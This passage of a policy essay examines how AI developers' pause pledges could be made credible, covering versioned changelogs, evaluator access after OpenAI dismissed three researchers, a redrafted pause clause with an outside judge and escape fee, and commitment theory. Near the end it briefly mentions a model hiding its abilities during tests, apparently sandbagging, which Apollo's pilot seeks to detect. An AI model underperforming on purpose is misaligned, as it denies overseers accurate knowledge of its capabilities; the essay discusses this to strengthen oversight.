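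A list of changes is useful only if readers can check it against the old text. Zhu found nine cases in which companies replaced a file at the same address or under the same version number without any new label. Anthropic's compliance framework has a good itemised history of four versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts. METR handles its own revisions better. When it updated a review of an Anthropic risk report in May, METR (2026) published the original and new versions together, with an appendix explaining the differences.

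Requiring advance notice of changes would make a pledge more believable than requiring a justification afterwards. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic loosened two commitments shortly before their deadlines. If no loosening could take effect until 90 days after publication, the old wording would have stayed in force, and the company would have had to comply or publicly break its word. Stricter rules could take effect immediately. Some revisions loosen one thing and tighten another, so a company might present a weaker pledge as a reform, and an outside judge would have to decide which revisions must wait.

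### Can insiders talk?

An evaluator relies on employees to learn what to look for, and a dispute at OpenAI showed how uncertain that help can be. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

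The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and answered that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can share information carelessly with an evaluator while doing the job conscientiously, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more eagerly against people who embarrass it. An outsider cannot decide between the accounts without the investigation's findings. Whoever is right, an engineer who sees three safety researchers lose their jobs in a dispute that involved METR will think hard before speaking to an evaluator. The terms that Apollo published five weeks later offer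 little reassurance, because if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR. A developer could fill the gap by publishing, before any dispute, which evaluators its staff may speak to and about what, and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. The company would lose some control over confidential research, but staff and outsiders could check any later dismissal against the published rule.

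### Rewriting one sentence

Many developers have made pledges like "We will pause if risks become unacceptable." The table turns this into one that an outsider could check. The wording and figures are invented.

| Addition | Wording |
|---|---|
| Test | We will stop training more capable models if novices using our model complete twice as many steps of a supervised laboratory task as novices with only a search engine. |
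| Default | If the trial has not ruled this out 60 days after a model finishes training, we will also stop. |
| Judge | An outside evaluator that we do not pay runs the trial and publishes the verdict. |
| Length | The stop begins within seven days of the verdict and lasts at least 60 days. |
| Exit condition | It ends when the evaluator finds that our safeguards have brought the result below the limit. |
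| Escape clause | We may resume early if a rival releases a model that fails the same trial. Our board and outside trustees must agree, we must publish our reasons 30 days ahead, and we forfeit $5 billion. |

With this test, two people who value a model's benefits differently can still agree on whether the company has to stop. But it covers only one danger, and a model that is useless to a novice biologist could be excellent at breaking into computers. The original sentence should therefore stay in the pledge, but only as an extra reason to stop. The test also needs to specify the software used with the model, because otherwise a company could pass by testing its model with poor tools. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that a weaker model with better supporting software can outperform a stronger one, EconoTimes reports.

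If a pledge requires a pause by default when results are unclear, a company no longer benefits from a slow trial. Anthropic's laboratory trial in biology ended without a clear result, so this clause would have forced the company to pause, possibly over a harmless model. A company can reduce that risk by starting its trial earlier or paying for a larger one.

Naming an evaluator as judge prevents the company from reinterpreting a bad result, but leaves it no remedy if the evaluator makes a mistake. Few organisations have the skill to run such a trial. An evaluator with the power to halt a company worth hundreds of billions would also come under pressure that METR, which can only publish, has not yet faced.

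A minimum length gives outsiders a date to check, but it wastes time if the engineers find a fix in the second week. The best length depends on how strong the developer's reputation is. In the earlier example, a developer that broke its pledge permanently lost trust worth 18 if everyone noticed. If it loses 3 for each month it pauses, the prospect of losing that trust can keep it paused for about six months, or three if outsiders notice a breach only half the time. Its reputation can therefore support the 60-day minimum in either case.

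The exit condition gives the company's engineers a definite goal, but nobody can guarantee that they will reach it within those six months. After that, the developer would do better to break its pledge than to keep it, so the pledge needs a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible.

The $5 billion could serve as the price of an early restart if the company paid it into an independent account when it made the pledge, and lost it for any early restart, with or without permission. Lohmann's reasoning gives a way to choose the amount. If an early restart is worth $3 billion in an ordinary race and $50 billion when a reckless rival is about to do something terrible, a price of $5 billion would deter a restart in the first case but not the second. A company that guesses these values badly will end up with a clause that it uses constantly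 or can never use. Letting a company buy its way out of a safety rule is also unattractive, although it would still need the approvals and have to publish its reasons.

Rivals' expectations can also undermine the exit clause. If they are confident that the developer will use it, they have less reason to hold back, and their next releases will give the developer an excuse to do so. Mutual pledges would help, because each company would know that its own restraint left the others without that excuse.

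The pledge also needs a rule for how it can be amended. Otherwise, the company can delete all six additions the day before trial results are reported. The company could promise to give 90 days' notice of changes, to itemise them, and not to loosen the pledge for any model already in training.

### Stale tests and unsigned pledges

A test this specific will go out of date, as the quick biology tests did. Research automation is even harder to test for. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the evidence in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of its tests of independent work, so its finding that they had not crossed the threshold rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A pledge written in 2024 around those tests would have been useless within two years, but it could have stayed useful if it had specified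 the question the tests were meant to answer and let an outside evaluator choose how to measure it. This would give the evaluator discretion that the company used to have, which is an improvement if the evaluator has less to gain from continued development.

Letting the evaluator choose the questions also makes a test harder to game, since a company cannot train its model to fail questions it has not seen. An evaluator with access to training data might notice if the company tried, and OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo partial access. It is harder to detect a model that hides its abilities on its own. Apollo's pilot will look for signs of this but may not find them.

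The more serious objection is that no company would sign the redrafted clause. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, found the same reluctance among governments deciding how firmly to fix their currencies. The stronger the commitment, the more a government loses by breaking it, so policymakers hold back from strong ones. AI developers have behaved similarly. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, and OpenAI's November terms for evaluators fell short of what Altman had promised in September. If critics insist on the full clause, companies may offer a vaguer promise or none at all.

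One way to make a pause pledge more believable is to ask for less at first. In Barro and Gordon's model, a modest promise can hold where an ambitious one fails, and a developer that would refuse an open-ended stop might likewise accept 60 days. An escape clause helps similarly, because the developer loses less if it has misjudged the future. If companies still refuse because they fear being the only one to sign, a law that binds all of them would remove that reason, but a legislature would have to be willing to pass it.

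The additions also differ greatly in how much they burden a developer. Forfeiting billions could put a company at a disadvantage, which its managers have a duty to take seriously. An itemised list of changes takes a few hours to prepare, and keeping old versions online costs almost nothing, so a developer would struggle to justify refusing either by pointing to its rivals.
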